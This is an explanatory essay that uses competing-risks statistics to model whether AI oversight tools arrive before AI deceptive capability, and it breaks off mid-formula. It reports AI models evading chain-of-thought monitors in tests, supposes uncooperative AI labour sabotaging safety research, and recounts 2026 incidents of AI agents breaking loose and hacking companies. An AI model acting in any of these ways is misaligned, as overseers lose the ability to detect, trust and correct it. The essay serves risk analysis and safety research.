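# Forecasting Whether Oversight Arrives Before Deceptive Capability: What Competing-Risks Theory Allows

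## What is a race between oversight and deceptive capability?

In a race between oversight and deceptive capability, the question is which of two dates comes first, the date when people have tools good enough to catch an AI system deceiving them or the date when an AI system becomes able to deceive the people and tools that check on it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described one version of this race as between research into the inner workings of AI models and the growth of the models' intelligence. The race between companies, or between the United States and China, to build the most powerful AI is a separate matter.

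Statisticians use competing-risks theory to study which of several possible events happens first. The data consist of the time and type of that first event. Most of the theory's vocabulary comes from the study of death, where a patient may die of cancer or heart disease but not both.

### The two events

Oversight is the set of methods people use to check what an AI system is doing and why. Testers can put a model through trial situations before its release, and monitors can read its outputs while it works. Interpretability researchers try to read the computation inside the model, which is needed because a system that deceives well will also give convincing answers when questioned. Amodei compares asking a model about its honesty to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

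The *oversight time* is the first date on which adequate tools are available to detect deception by the AI systems then in use. A tool that exposes every deception by an old model does not count if it fails on those systems.

Deceptive capability is the ability to give overseers a false belief about what the system has done or would do, without their noticing. Stating a falsehood by mistake does not count, and a model can have the capability without ever using it. The *capability time* is the date at which an AI system can first deceive the overseers it faces. The same system might fool a hurried reviewer who sees only its final answer but fail to fool a team with better tools. Each date in the race therefore depends partly on progress on the other side, which is one reason to doubt that the two dates are independent.

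Competing-risks theory applies to this race even though neither event is fatal. In *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks*, Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) count non-fatal events, such as diagnoses of cancer and heart disease, as competing risks whenever the researcher wants to know which came first.

### Origins in the study of mortality

Competing-risks thinking began in the middle of the eighteenth century, when Europeans were arguing over inoculation and the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli asked how many more people would reach each age if nobody died of smallpox. *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) retraces his calculation. Bernoulli had a life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had computed from Breslau's records, which combined all causes of death. Everyone in the table faced two risks, smallpox and everything else, which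 in Birnbaum's phrase "competed for his life". Whichever came first determined how long the person lived, so a death from smallpox did not show how long the victim would otherwise have lived.

Bernoulli filled the gap by assuming that, at every age, smallpox each year attacks one in eight of the people who have not yet had it and kills one in eight of those it attacks. In Halley's table, 598 of 1,300 newborns were alive at twenty. Bernoulli calculated that about 678 would be alive at that age without smallpox.

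Actuaries did most of the later work (Seal, 1977, *Studies in the History of Probability and Statistics. XXXV*). They needed it for pension funds, whose members could leave the workforce by dying or by becoming disabled. In the late nineteenth century, German actuaries argued over whether it made sense to speak of the death rate workers would have if disability did not exist. Karup championed such figures, but others objected that removing one cause of exit would change the rates of the others, as critics had already argued in the smallpox dispute. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the name "competing risks" in 1950.

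### The vocabulary

Suppose every patient in a large group will die of either cancer or heart disease. A patient's *latent time* for cancer is the age at which cancer would kill them if heart disease did not kill them first. Every patient has two latent times, but the records show only the earlier one. If a patient dies of a heart attack at 74, their latent time for cancer is some later age that nobody will learn. In the AI race, the two latent times are the oversight time and the capability time.

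The *marginal distribution* of the cancer times is their spread over all the patients, regardless of whether the people prone to early cancer are also prone to early heart disease. If a forecaster gives a probability for each year in which adequate oversight tools might arrive, but doesn't say how the arrival year relates to the capability time, the forecast is a marginal distribution.

The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that an event has not happened by time t. When the event is death from either cause, S(t) is the share of patients still alive. For AI, S(t) is the probability that neither adequate oversight nor deceptive capability has arrived by date t.

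A *hazard* is the rate at which an event happens among cases where it has not yet happened. The hazard of death at 75 is the death rate among patients who have reached 75, and the hazard of deceptive capability in some future year is its rate of arrival that year if it has not arrived earlier. Because a hazard is a rate, it has to be converted into a probability. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) gives the rule for a constant hazard: risk = 1 − e^(−rate × time). A constant hazard of 0.1 a year means a probability of 9.5% over one year and 63% over ten.

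With two events in play, the records bear directly on a narrower quantity. The *cause-specific hazard* of cancer death is the rate of cancer death among patients who have died of neither disease. If T is the time of the first event and D its type, the cause-specific hazard of type k at time t is the limit, as the interval Δ shrinks to zero, of

P(t ≤ T < t + Δ and D = k, given T ≥ t) / Δ.

The cause-specific hazard of oversight is the rate at which adequate oversight tools arrive, given that neither they nor deceptive capability exists yet. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, treat the cause-specific hazard as the fundamental concept in competing risks, because these hazards contain all the relevant information in the observations.

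*Cumulative incidence* is the probability that a given event happens by a certain date and before any competing event. For cancer at age 80, it is the share of all patients who have died of cancer by that age. For oversight in 2035, it is the probability that adequate tools arrive by 2035 and before deceptive capability. The calculation multiplies the probability that neither event has happened yet by the cause-specific hazard at each moment, then adds up the results over all moments up to the date. In symbols, it is the integral of λ(s)S(s) from 0 to t, where λ is the cause-specific hazard and S is the survival function for both events together.

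*Net probability* is the probability that one event happens by a date if the other is prevented. Bernoulli calculated this when he estimated how many people would die by a given age if smallpox were eliminated. A clinical example is the share of patients who would die of cancer by 80 if heart disease did not exist. The AI version is the probability that adequate oversight arrives by 2035 if something prevents deceptive capability from ever arriving. The National Vital Statistics System's *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013) gives official figures of both kinds for 33 causes of death, with one set of tables for mortality as it occurred and another for mortality with a cause removed.

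Analysts who confuse net probability with cumulative incidence can make large errors. Austin and colleagues followed patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure and found that 36.8% had died of cardiovascular causes within five years. A standard method, which drops patients from the count when they die of something else and treats the remaining patients as representative of them, gave 43.0%. Among 156,245 Danish patients with a blood clot in a vein, Sørensen and colleagues estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death at 23.5%, while the same method gave 30.7%. The error is clearest in data that Putter and colleagues analysed on 329 men with HIV, for whom the two possible first events were AIDS and the appearance of a more dangerous form of the virus. The cumulative incidences after thirteen years are 0.408 and 0.375, but the standard method gives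 0.567 and 0.496, which add up to more than 1 even though only one event can come first.

The shortcut's figures are true net probabilities only if the causes of death are independent. Even then, they describe a world in which the other cause is gone and nothing else has changed. Putter and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for machine parts but think it will rarely hold for people.

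The *first-arrival probability* is the probability that oversight arrives before deceptive capability, however long that takes. It equals the cumulative incidence of oversight with no time limit. Its clinical counterpart is the share of patients who eventually die of cancer rather than heart disease.

### A worked example

Suppose oversight arrives at a constant hazard of 0.1 a year and deceptive capability at a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, and that the two arrival times are independent. These rates are not estimates. They are illustrative values that make the arithmetic easy.

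The probability that oversight has not arrived by year t is e^(−0.1t), and the probability that deceptive capability has not arrived is e^(−0.2t). Because the times are independent, the probability that neither has arrived is the product:

S(t) = e^(−0.1t) × e^(−0.2t) = e^(−0.3t).

For oversight to come first at around time s, both events must have held off until s, and oversight must then arrive in the next short interval ds. The probability of that is 0.1 × e^(−0.3s) ds. Adding up over all moments from now to year t yields the cumulative incidence of oversight:

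(0.1 / 0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.3t)).

As t grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the probability that oversight arrives first approaches 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3. For any constant hazards a for oversight and b for deceptive capability, the limit is a / (a + b).

The probability that neither event has happened after three years is e^(−0.9), or about 0.41. The remaining 0.59 divides in the ratio of the hazards, 1:2, so oversight has come first with probability 0.20 and deceptive capability with probability 0.40. (The three figures add to 1.01 because of rounding.) The same calculation gives the other rows below, with net probabilities alongside for comparison.

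| Time from now | Oversight first | Capability first | Neither yet | Net probability of oversight | Net probability of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 years | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the ten-year row, the probability that adequate oversight arrives within ten years is 0.63 if deceptive capability is ignored. The probability that it arrives within ten years and before deceptive capability is only 0.32. The difference is the probability that adequate oversight arrives within the decade but after a system can already deceive its overseers.

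Averages can mislead in the opposite direction, by making it seem that oversight has no real chance of arriving first. With these hazards, the mean wait is ten years for oversight and five for deceptive capability, but oversight still arrives first one time in three because both waits vary a great deal around their means.

The answer of 1/3 does not require constant hazards. If both hazards change over time but the cause-specific hazard of deceptive capability stays at twice that of oversight, the probability that oversight arrives first is still 1/3, provided one of the events eventually happens. The changes affect only when the first event happens. If the ratio changes, the probability depends on the whole path of both hazards, which matter most while it is still likely that neither event has happened.

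### Two differences from medicine

A hazard of 0.1 a year for oversight must express a forecaster's degree of belief, perhaps informed by events that resemble the arrival of oversight in some respects. It can't be an observed frequency, because there is only one world, and oversight and deceptive capability will each arrive in it at most once. A statistician studying hospital deaths, by contrast, can count how many of thousands of patients died of each cause. The formulas work the same way in both cases, but the grounds for trusting the numbers are very different.

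People can also change the hazards. Doctors do this too, but they can compare treated patients with untreated ones, and publishing a death rate doesn't affect the deaths already counted in it. The likely readers of a forecast about AI include executives and officials whose decisions help set both hazards. More money and talent for interpretability might raise the hazard of oversight. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting the growth of AI capability, might lower the hazard of deceptive capability. In the invented example, doubling the oversight hazard to 0.2 would raise the probability that oversight arrives first from 1/3 to 1/2, and so would halving the deceptive-capability hazard to 0.1. With both hazards at 0.2, the mean wait for the first event is two and a half years, and with both at 0.1 it is five.

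## Does the first arrival settle the outcome?

With the invented hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 a year, oversight arrives first one time in three. The chance that people stay in control may differ, because it also depends on what happens after the first arrival. Adequate oversight tools might work forever or only until a stronger model defeats them, and they might exist for years before anyone installs them.

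### When the first event ends the process

In classic competing risks, the first event rules out the other. Death does this by nature, but analysts can also treat an event as final because of the question they are studying. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* describes relapse and death from the treatment as competing risks in cancer research, even though a patient who relapses is still alive and may respond to another drug. Relapse is final in these studies because it means the treatment has failed.

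The first arrival settles whether adequate oversight tools will exist before any AI system can deceive its overseers, whatever happens next. A forecaster who gives this a probability of 1/3 has said nothing about who will be in control ten years later, which is one reason the wording of such questions matters.

The first arrival also settles the outcome only if each event would permanently block the other. One argument that they would is that AI systems help build and test their successors. If overseers can confirm that today's systems are honest, they can use those systems to check the next generation, which can then check the one after. If a deceptive system gets past the overseers first, it can sabotage the tools that would have exposed it. People who say humanity has only one chance to get AI right are assuming something like this. If they are correct, the total probability of a good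 outcome is 1/3.

Neither arrival clearly settles the outcome. A system that can deceive its overseers may never do so, and they may improve their tools and catch it later. Oversight that arrives first may not stay effective, and control may be lost gradually, as in the mathematical model in EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, which has no single handover event.

### When only loss of control is final

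Statisticians call two events *semi-competing risks* when one rules out the other but not the reverse. *SemiCompRisks* (2018), which describes software for analysing such data, credits the idea to Fine and colleagues in 2001. *Fitting a shared frailty illness-death model to left-truncated semi-competing risks data* uses the example of dementia and death. Death rules out developing dementia later, but people with dementia can still die.

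For AI, the final event would be loss of control, the point after which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems. It could prevent adequate oversight from ever arriving. Oversight gives no such guarantee in return, because AI capability keeps growing and a later system may defeat the tools. A *multi-state model* shows the possible histories as moves between states:

```
                   λ1                     λ3
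Neither event  ─────────►  Oversight  ─────────►  Loss of control
      │                                                  ▲
      └────────────────────────  λ2  ────────────────────┘
```

Each arrow has a hazard:

- λ1 is the rate at which oversight arrives while neither event has happened.
- λ2 is the rate at which people lose control while neither event has happened.
- λ3 is the rate at which people lose control after oversight has arrived.

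The first two are cause-specific hazards, as in ordinary competing risks. The third is missing from the ordinary framework, which stops at the first event. *SemiCompRisks* calls stopping there the framework's main disadvantage, because what happens after the first event carries information about how the two events are related.

The model has no transition from loss of control to oversight. If people lose control in 2032, it is hard to say what a latent time of 2036 for adequate oversight would mean. Ross Prentice and colleagues advised analysts to avoid latent times and work with the transition hazards, which can be estimated from data. *The versatility of multi-state models for the analysis of longitudinal data* extends that advice to semi-competing risks.

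To put numbers on the diagram, suppose that the first AI system able to deceive its overseers takes control at once. Then λ1 is 0.1 and λ2 is 0.2, as in the invented example. The probability that oversight has arrived by year t and people are still in control is

λ1 / (λ1 + λ2 − λ3) × (e^(−λ3 t) − e^(−(λ1 + λ2) t)).

The table shows the result for three values of λ3, which are also invented.

| Hazard of losing control once oversight has arrived (λ3) | Oversight and control after 10 years | Oversight and control after 30 years |
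|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 a year | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 a year | 0.09 | 0.002 |

Oversight arrives first equally often in all three rows. In the top row, it protects people permanently. In the bottom row, it makes no difference, because people lose control at the same rate with or without it. In the middle row, it cuts that rate by three quarters, but with any constant hazard above zero, the probability of staying in control still falls to zero in the long run. In that case, oversight gives people an average of twenty years.

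Many writers on AI safety argue that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, must be ahead when dangerous systems first appear and must keep improving as the systems do. In the multi-state model, this means that λ3 has to keep falling, fast enough that its total over all future years is finite. If it starts at 0.05 and falls by about 10% a year, the total is about 0.5, and the probability of never losing control after oversight arrives is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Multiplying by the 1/3 chance that oversight arrives first gives a probability of 0.20 that oversight arrives first and control is never lost.

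λ3 might fall if researchers eventually learn to build systems that are safe by design and need little checking. The danger would then be concentrated in the years before they do. But once AI systems do most of the research, capability and safety work may speed up together, and whichever field was behind at that point would stay behind.

Analysts also have to choose what λ3 depends on. *Penalized Estimation of Frailty-Based Illness-Death Models for Semi-Competing Risks* (2022) describes a "semi-Markov" version, in which the hazard depends on the time since the non-final event. This version would suit AI if overseers get better with practice, or if developers gradually train their models to pass a familiar test. If the main danger is the strength of each year's new models, the hazard should depend on calendar time instead.

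### When the standard of adequacy moves

Each stronger AI model raises the standard for adequate oversight, so tools can meet it one year and miss it the next.

Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, has recently become less effective. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra sometimes succeeded in tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their own recent models. These reports show a decline, but they don't establish that the monitoring was ever adequate. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than its predecessor overall,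 with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. However, weaker monitoring could also reduce the number of flags.

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

- The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for hard problems.
- People can read what it writes.
- The text reflects the computation that the model actually performs.
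- The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
- Reading the reasoning reveals more than watching the model's actions alone.

The tool works only while all five conditions hold, so it starts working when the last one is met and stops when any one fails.

Progress in capability can itself break these conditions. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models which are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, can also increase the model's control over what it writes. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to be easier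 to monitor worked even on models that had become harder to monitor, but it does not establish how well the gains survive further training.

If oversight can arrive, disappear and return, a single arrival date omits most of what matters. It is more useful to track a gap: the capability of the strongest AI that overseers can reliably check, minus that of the strongest AI in use. Both capabilities are rising, and oversight is adequate while the gap is positive. If overseers use the best tools available, oversight arrives when the gap rises above zero, and deceptive capability arrives when it falls below. Asking whether oversight is "first" then means asking whether the gap is positive now and when it will next change sign. Amodei's race between interpretability and model intelligence has this form, since both keep advancing.

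Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured curves of this kind. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. Each model received a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

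The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, greater ability improved detection faster than deception. In a game where one model hides a flaw in a computer program and another inspects the code, greater ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the inspector. The gap can therefore widen on one task while it closes on another.

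Overseers may remain weak despite a favourable trend. Engels and colleagues also analysed chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. They calculated that oversight of a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debating game but only 13.5% of the time in Mafia.

The date when oversight stops being adequate depends on the standard it has to meet. Suppose, with invented ratings, that overseers begin 200 points ahead and gain 100 points a year, while the systems they check gain 150. The lead after t years is 200 − 50t, which reaches zero after four years. Over that time, the overseers' chance of winning falls from 76% to 50%. But if adequate oversight means winning 19 times out of 20, it requires a lead of about 512 points, so these overseers were inadequate from the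 start.

Real progress is less steady than this. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review models in which an event happens when a randomly changing quantity first reaches a boundary. One such model represents a strike by the distance between management and labour, and the strike ends when the distance reaches zero. The same mathematics can describe an overseer's lead. Let the lead start at x₀ and grow by an average of μ a year, with random changes of variance σ² a year. If μ is positive, the probability that the lead ever disappears is

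e^(−2x₀μ/σ²).

With x₀ = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the probability that overseers ever lose the lead is 0.37. Doubling the starting lead reduces it to 0.14. If μ is zero, so that overseers only keep pace on average, they are certain to lose the lead eventually.

When oversight first becomes adequate, x₀ is zero, and the formula gives a probability of 1 that oversight will become inadequate again. The first arrival is therefore good news only if overseers then build a lead. Even then, the formula may understate the risk, because it assumes that the lead changes continuously, while the release of one new model could eliminate a comfortable lead in a day.

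### When oversight needs a head start

A large enough quantum computer would break the encryption that now protects much of the internet. The US standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024, so the defence came before the attack. Data are still at risk because organisations have to install the replacements, and attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

The rule takes its name from Michele Mosca, who warned in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that systems holding long-term secrets need to switch well before the machine exists. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years the switch takes, and z the number of years until the attack becomes possible. The last message under the old encryption goes out in year y and has to stay secret until year x + y. *Mosca's inequality* says that the data are in danger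 if

x + y > z.

For payment data, *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts x at roughly five to ten years and y at up to two years for cloud systems. With x at eight years and y at two, the data are in danger if the attack comes within ten years. The 26 experts surveyed for Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* put the chance of that at 28% to 49%. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, leave more time for the switch. As Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* explains, they only need replacing before the machine exists, so x is zero.

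A shorter z can change what people have to do today. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), Filippo Valsorda says he abandoned an article that advised engineers to take their time adapting systems to the larger new signatures. That advice made sense for a 2035 deadline but not for a 2029 one.

Delaying the start also uses up the lead. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) simulated Bitcoin and Ethereum's switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. A switch started in 2026 finished between 2029 and 2031, well before a quantum computer that arrived in 2035. The switch finished too late only when the quantum computer arrived early and the start was delayed until about 2033.

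The inequality carries over to AI with one change. Let y be the time between the invention of an adequate tool and its use on every AI system that matters. A secret's lifetime has no exact counterpart, so let x instead be the time overseers need to test the tool on systems that cannot yet fool it. Once a system can fool it, a clean result might mean either honesty or successful deception. If testing has to come before installation, the required lead is L = x + y, and "oversight first" means that the oversight time plus L falls before the capability time. If a company promises a reliable lie detector for AI by a certain year, that year is the tool's date of invention, and protection starts later.

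In the invented example, oversight arrives first with probability 1/3, and deceptive capability must then hold off for another L years. The probability of both is

(1/3) × e^(−0.2L).

If testing and installation each take a year, the probability that the oversight tool arrives early enough to be useful is 0.22. The probability that it arrives before deceptive capability but too late to be useful is another 0.11. If the company can cut the required lead from two years to one, the probability of success rises to 0.27. With a two-year lead, researchers would have to raise the hazard of oversight from 0.10 to about 0.137 to achieve the same gain.

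This calculation assumes that the tool still works when the company switches it on. In the invented ratings, AI systems gain 150 points a year. A tool that starts 200 points ahead of them and does not improve during two years of testing and installation is 100 points behind when full use begins. Its chance of winning has dropped from 76% to 36%.

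## Why do the two arrival times depend on each other?

In AI, the oversight time and the capability time probably depend on each other, because the same companies, computers and, increasingly, AI systems help to bring about both events. The invented example treats the two times as independent, so a forecaster who learned one date would learn nothing about the other. The dependence arises in several ways, some of which make early capability go with early oversight, while others make it go with late oversight.

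### Common causes and after-effects

Smoking raises a patient's hazard of both cancer and heart disease. Patients prone to early cancer therefore tend to be prone to early heart disease, even if neither disease causes the other. This shared cause makes the two latent times correlated across patients. AI has only one history, so the correlation is instead across the futures that a forecaster considers possible. It is positive if early oversight and early deceptive capability tend to occur in the same futures, and negative if early deceptive capability tends to occur with late oversight.

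A heart attack may also frighten a patient into giving up smoking, which lowers the hazard of cancer. Here one event changes the other's hazard. Latent times exclude this effect by definition, and it cannot alter the first-arrival probability because it begins only after something has arrived. Suppose the arrival of deceptive capability alarms people so much that the hazard of oversight jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. Oversight still comes first one time in three. When it comes second, the mean wait for it after deceptive capability arrives falls from ten years to two, which may matter a great deal for what happens next.

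Forecasters asking whether oversight or deceptive capability comes first have to look for influences that act before either has arrived. They cannot infer the resulting correlation between the two arrival times from records of first events alone, so they need to reason about causes.

### Compute and automated research

More computing power lets companies train stronger models and lets safety researchers run more experiments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two further reasons safety research might advance along with the strongest models. Researchers can study the systems they are worried about instead of weaker stand-ins, and capable AI systems can do some of the research themselves. Oversight and deceptive capability then both arrive earlier, so their arrival times are positively correlated.

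A shared research speed need not change the odds of which arrives first. Suppose AI research as a whole is either slow or fast, with equal probability, and both hazards are half their usual values in the slow case and one and a half times in the fast case. The mean waits for oversight and deceptive capability are 20 and 10 years if research is slow, and 6.7 and 3.3 years if it is fast. In both cases, oversight comes first one time in three. A forecaster who knows the spread of each date but treats them as independent will get 0.35 instead of 0.33, because the calculation includes futures in which oversight research is fast while capability research is slow. The error grows with the uncertainty about speed. If the multipliers are 0.2 and 1.8, the forecaster gets 0.38.

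A shared driver can also speed up one event more than the other. If fast research raises the hazard of oversight to 0.15 and the hazard of deceptive capability to 0.6, both events tend to come sooner, but the probability that oversight comes first falls to 0.2. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a positive correlation alone whether faster progress makes oversight more likely to come first.

### AI labour that may not cooperate

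AI companies expect to rely on AI for safety work as well as for building models. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, they have effectively admitted that once AI systems improve themselves, AI will have to take over safety work because human researchers would be too slow.

Paul Christiano described the same plan in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published on 16 November. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He expects the next few generations of models to benefit from better grading and from fixes for models that game their grades. But he doesn't think any of today's approaches, on its own, has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under human control.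 The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly accelerating AI research.

Paul Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He says the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him naming the increasing automation of AI development as his main short-term worry. The AI labour that is supposed to solve alignment thus also makes the problem urgent, which leaves little time to check the work it produces.

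The plan also works only if the AI systems cooperate. EleutherAI points out that overseers who fall behind lose the help they need to catch up.

AI labour can therefore speed up oversight or delay it. Suppose the hazard of deceptive capability stays at 0.2, and AI labour is equally likely to triple the hazard of oversight to 0.3 or, by sabotaging the research, to cut it to 0.02. Oversight comes first with probability 0.60 if the AI cooperates and 0.09 if it does not. The average is 0.35, close to the original one in three, but a forecaster who reports only that number leaves out the most important thing to find out, which is whether the AI will cooperate. If the uncooperative systems are also the ones that learn to deceive early, oversight will tend to arrive late when deceptive capability arrives early, and this route makes the correlation between the two arrival times negative.

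### Safeguards that fail together

Christiano's 50% ceiling applies to each approach individually. If four approaches each had a 50% chance of failing and their failures were independent, all four would fail only one time in sixteen. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether safety techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions.

If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, the probability is 10%, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the overall risk. If a condition that defeats every safeguard has a 2% chance of holding, the overall risk cannot fall below 2%, no matter how many such safeguards developers add.

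Dung and Mai then judge seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. One is that AI systems develop strong deceptive tendencies early in training. The others are:

- Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety.
- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave broadly.
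- Checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training gives way to dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail | Vulnerable to early deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers | 5 | Yes |
| RLAIF | An AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | Yes |
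| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear | No |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty | 2 | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1, with 2 unclear | No |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and the results train a stronger one | 2 | Unclear |

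The three cheapest techniques, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering share far fewer. If developers can combine those two, the main remaining weakness is dangerous generalisation. Iterated amplification is harder to assess, because the paper's summary table lists neither deception nor collusion as a risk for it, while the text describes both as risks.

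The last column matters for the race because at least four of the seven techniques may fail if deceptive tendencies appear early, and in that case the capability time is probably early too. This is another reason to expect early deceptive capability to go with late oversight. The evidence is indirect because Dung and Mai reached their verdicts by argument rather than experiment. They also left monitoring and safety tests out of the comparison, although an AI monitor trained with RLHF could inherit RLHF's weaknesses.

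Work on oversight can also make deceptive capability arrive sooner. Dung and Mai warn that developers who use representation engineering to train a model may teach it to deceive more effectively. The model learns to avoid whatever the tool detects, and it can do that by hiding it from the tool.

### Racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as basing one's decisions about AI development on the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence before anyone else. They argue that racing damages safety research in two ways.

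Suppose racing between companies doubles the speed of AI development. Each generation of models is then replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work. They have made less progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety and into building stronger models. Racing therefore brings the capability time forward and may push the oversight time back. If forecasters are unsure how hard companies will race, that uncertainty makes the correlation between the two times negative.

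The strongest counterargument is the dependence of safety research on frontier models, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge. If researchers can learn what they need only from stronger models, slowing down would slow them as well. The invented hazards show how much turns on this. Suppose racing doubles the hazard of deceptive capability to 0.4:

| Effect of racing on the hazard of oversight | Hazard of oversight | Probability that oversight comes first |
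|---|---|---|
| It doubles, because safety research keeps pace with the frontier | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| It does not change | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| It halves, because companies move labour away from safety | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Racing to build more capable models leaves the odds that oversight arrives before deceptive capability unchanged only if oversight research speeds up just as much and loses no researchers to the race. Having better models to study might make up for some of the lost time, but not for the loss of researchers who have moved to other work.

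Racing also makes oversight less useful once it exists. A test that shows a model is dangerous doesn't protect anyone if competition keeps the company from stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of such tests, and so relies on developers being able to hold back.

### Visible incidents

Some researchers expect AI failures to help overseers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who argues that developers can learn from repeated alignment failures because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. An incident can also lead governments to act. *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, a 2026 modelling project, traces feedback loops between AI capability, public harm and regulation.

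An incident before either event can bring oversight forward and delay deceptive capability. If it doubled the invented hazard for oversight from 0.1 to 0.2 and halved the one for deceptive capability from 0.2 to 0.1, the probability that oversight comes first would rise from one in three to two in three. An incident caused by the first successful deception comes too late to affect that probability, though it may speed up the recovery.

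The summer of 2026 shows how slowly this route can work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name, reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a public account only at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the incidents were much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and his co-authors campaign against building superhuman AI, and their account reflects that, but the delay matters even if one disagrees with them. If superintelligence could be a year away, two or three months of silence use up a good part of the time to respond.

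A deeper problem with relying on incidents is that only failed deceptions come to light. Incidents may therefore become rarer as AI systems approach the capability time, even if the systems' behaviour has not improved. Christiano doubts that companies' risk assessment is mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

Several of these routes form feedback loops, and verbal argument is a poor way to work out where a loop leads. In August 2026, EleutherAI published a mathematical model of one of them. The model divides the labour that builds each new generation of AI into two pools. Cooperative AI labour helps to improve oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee or correct, and tends to produce successors that also do this. Labour is divided by task, so an AI system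 that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

Human developers form a third source of labour, which stays constant in size while AI labour grows. In place of calendar time, the model uses a clock that advances by one unit whenever total AI labour grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The main quantities are shares or ratios:

- q_u and q_c are the uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labour, which add up to 1.
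- q_h is human labour divided by AI labour. It starts at 5 and shrinks towards zero.
- k is *leakage*, the rate at which people and cooperative AI produce uncooperative labour by accident. Its central value is 0.062 for both.
- r is the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour. Its central value is 1.
- O_fix is the share of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed. It starts at about 0.28.

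In slightly simplified notation, uncooperative labour has two sources, accidental leakage and its own reproduction:

G = k(q_c + q_h) + r q_u.

Fixes intercept a fraction O_fix of this flow, so the amount that gets through is

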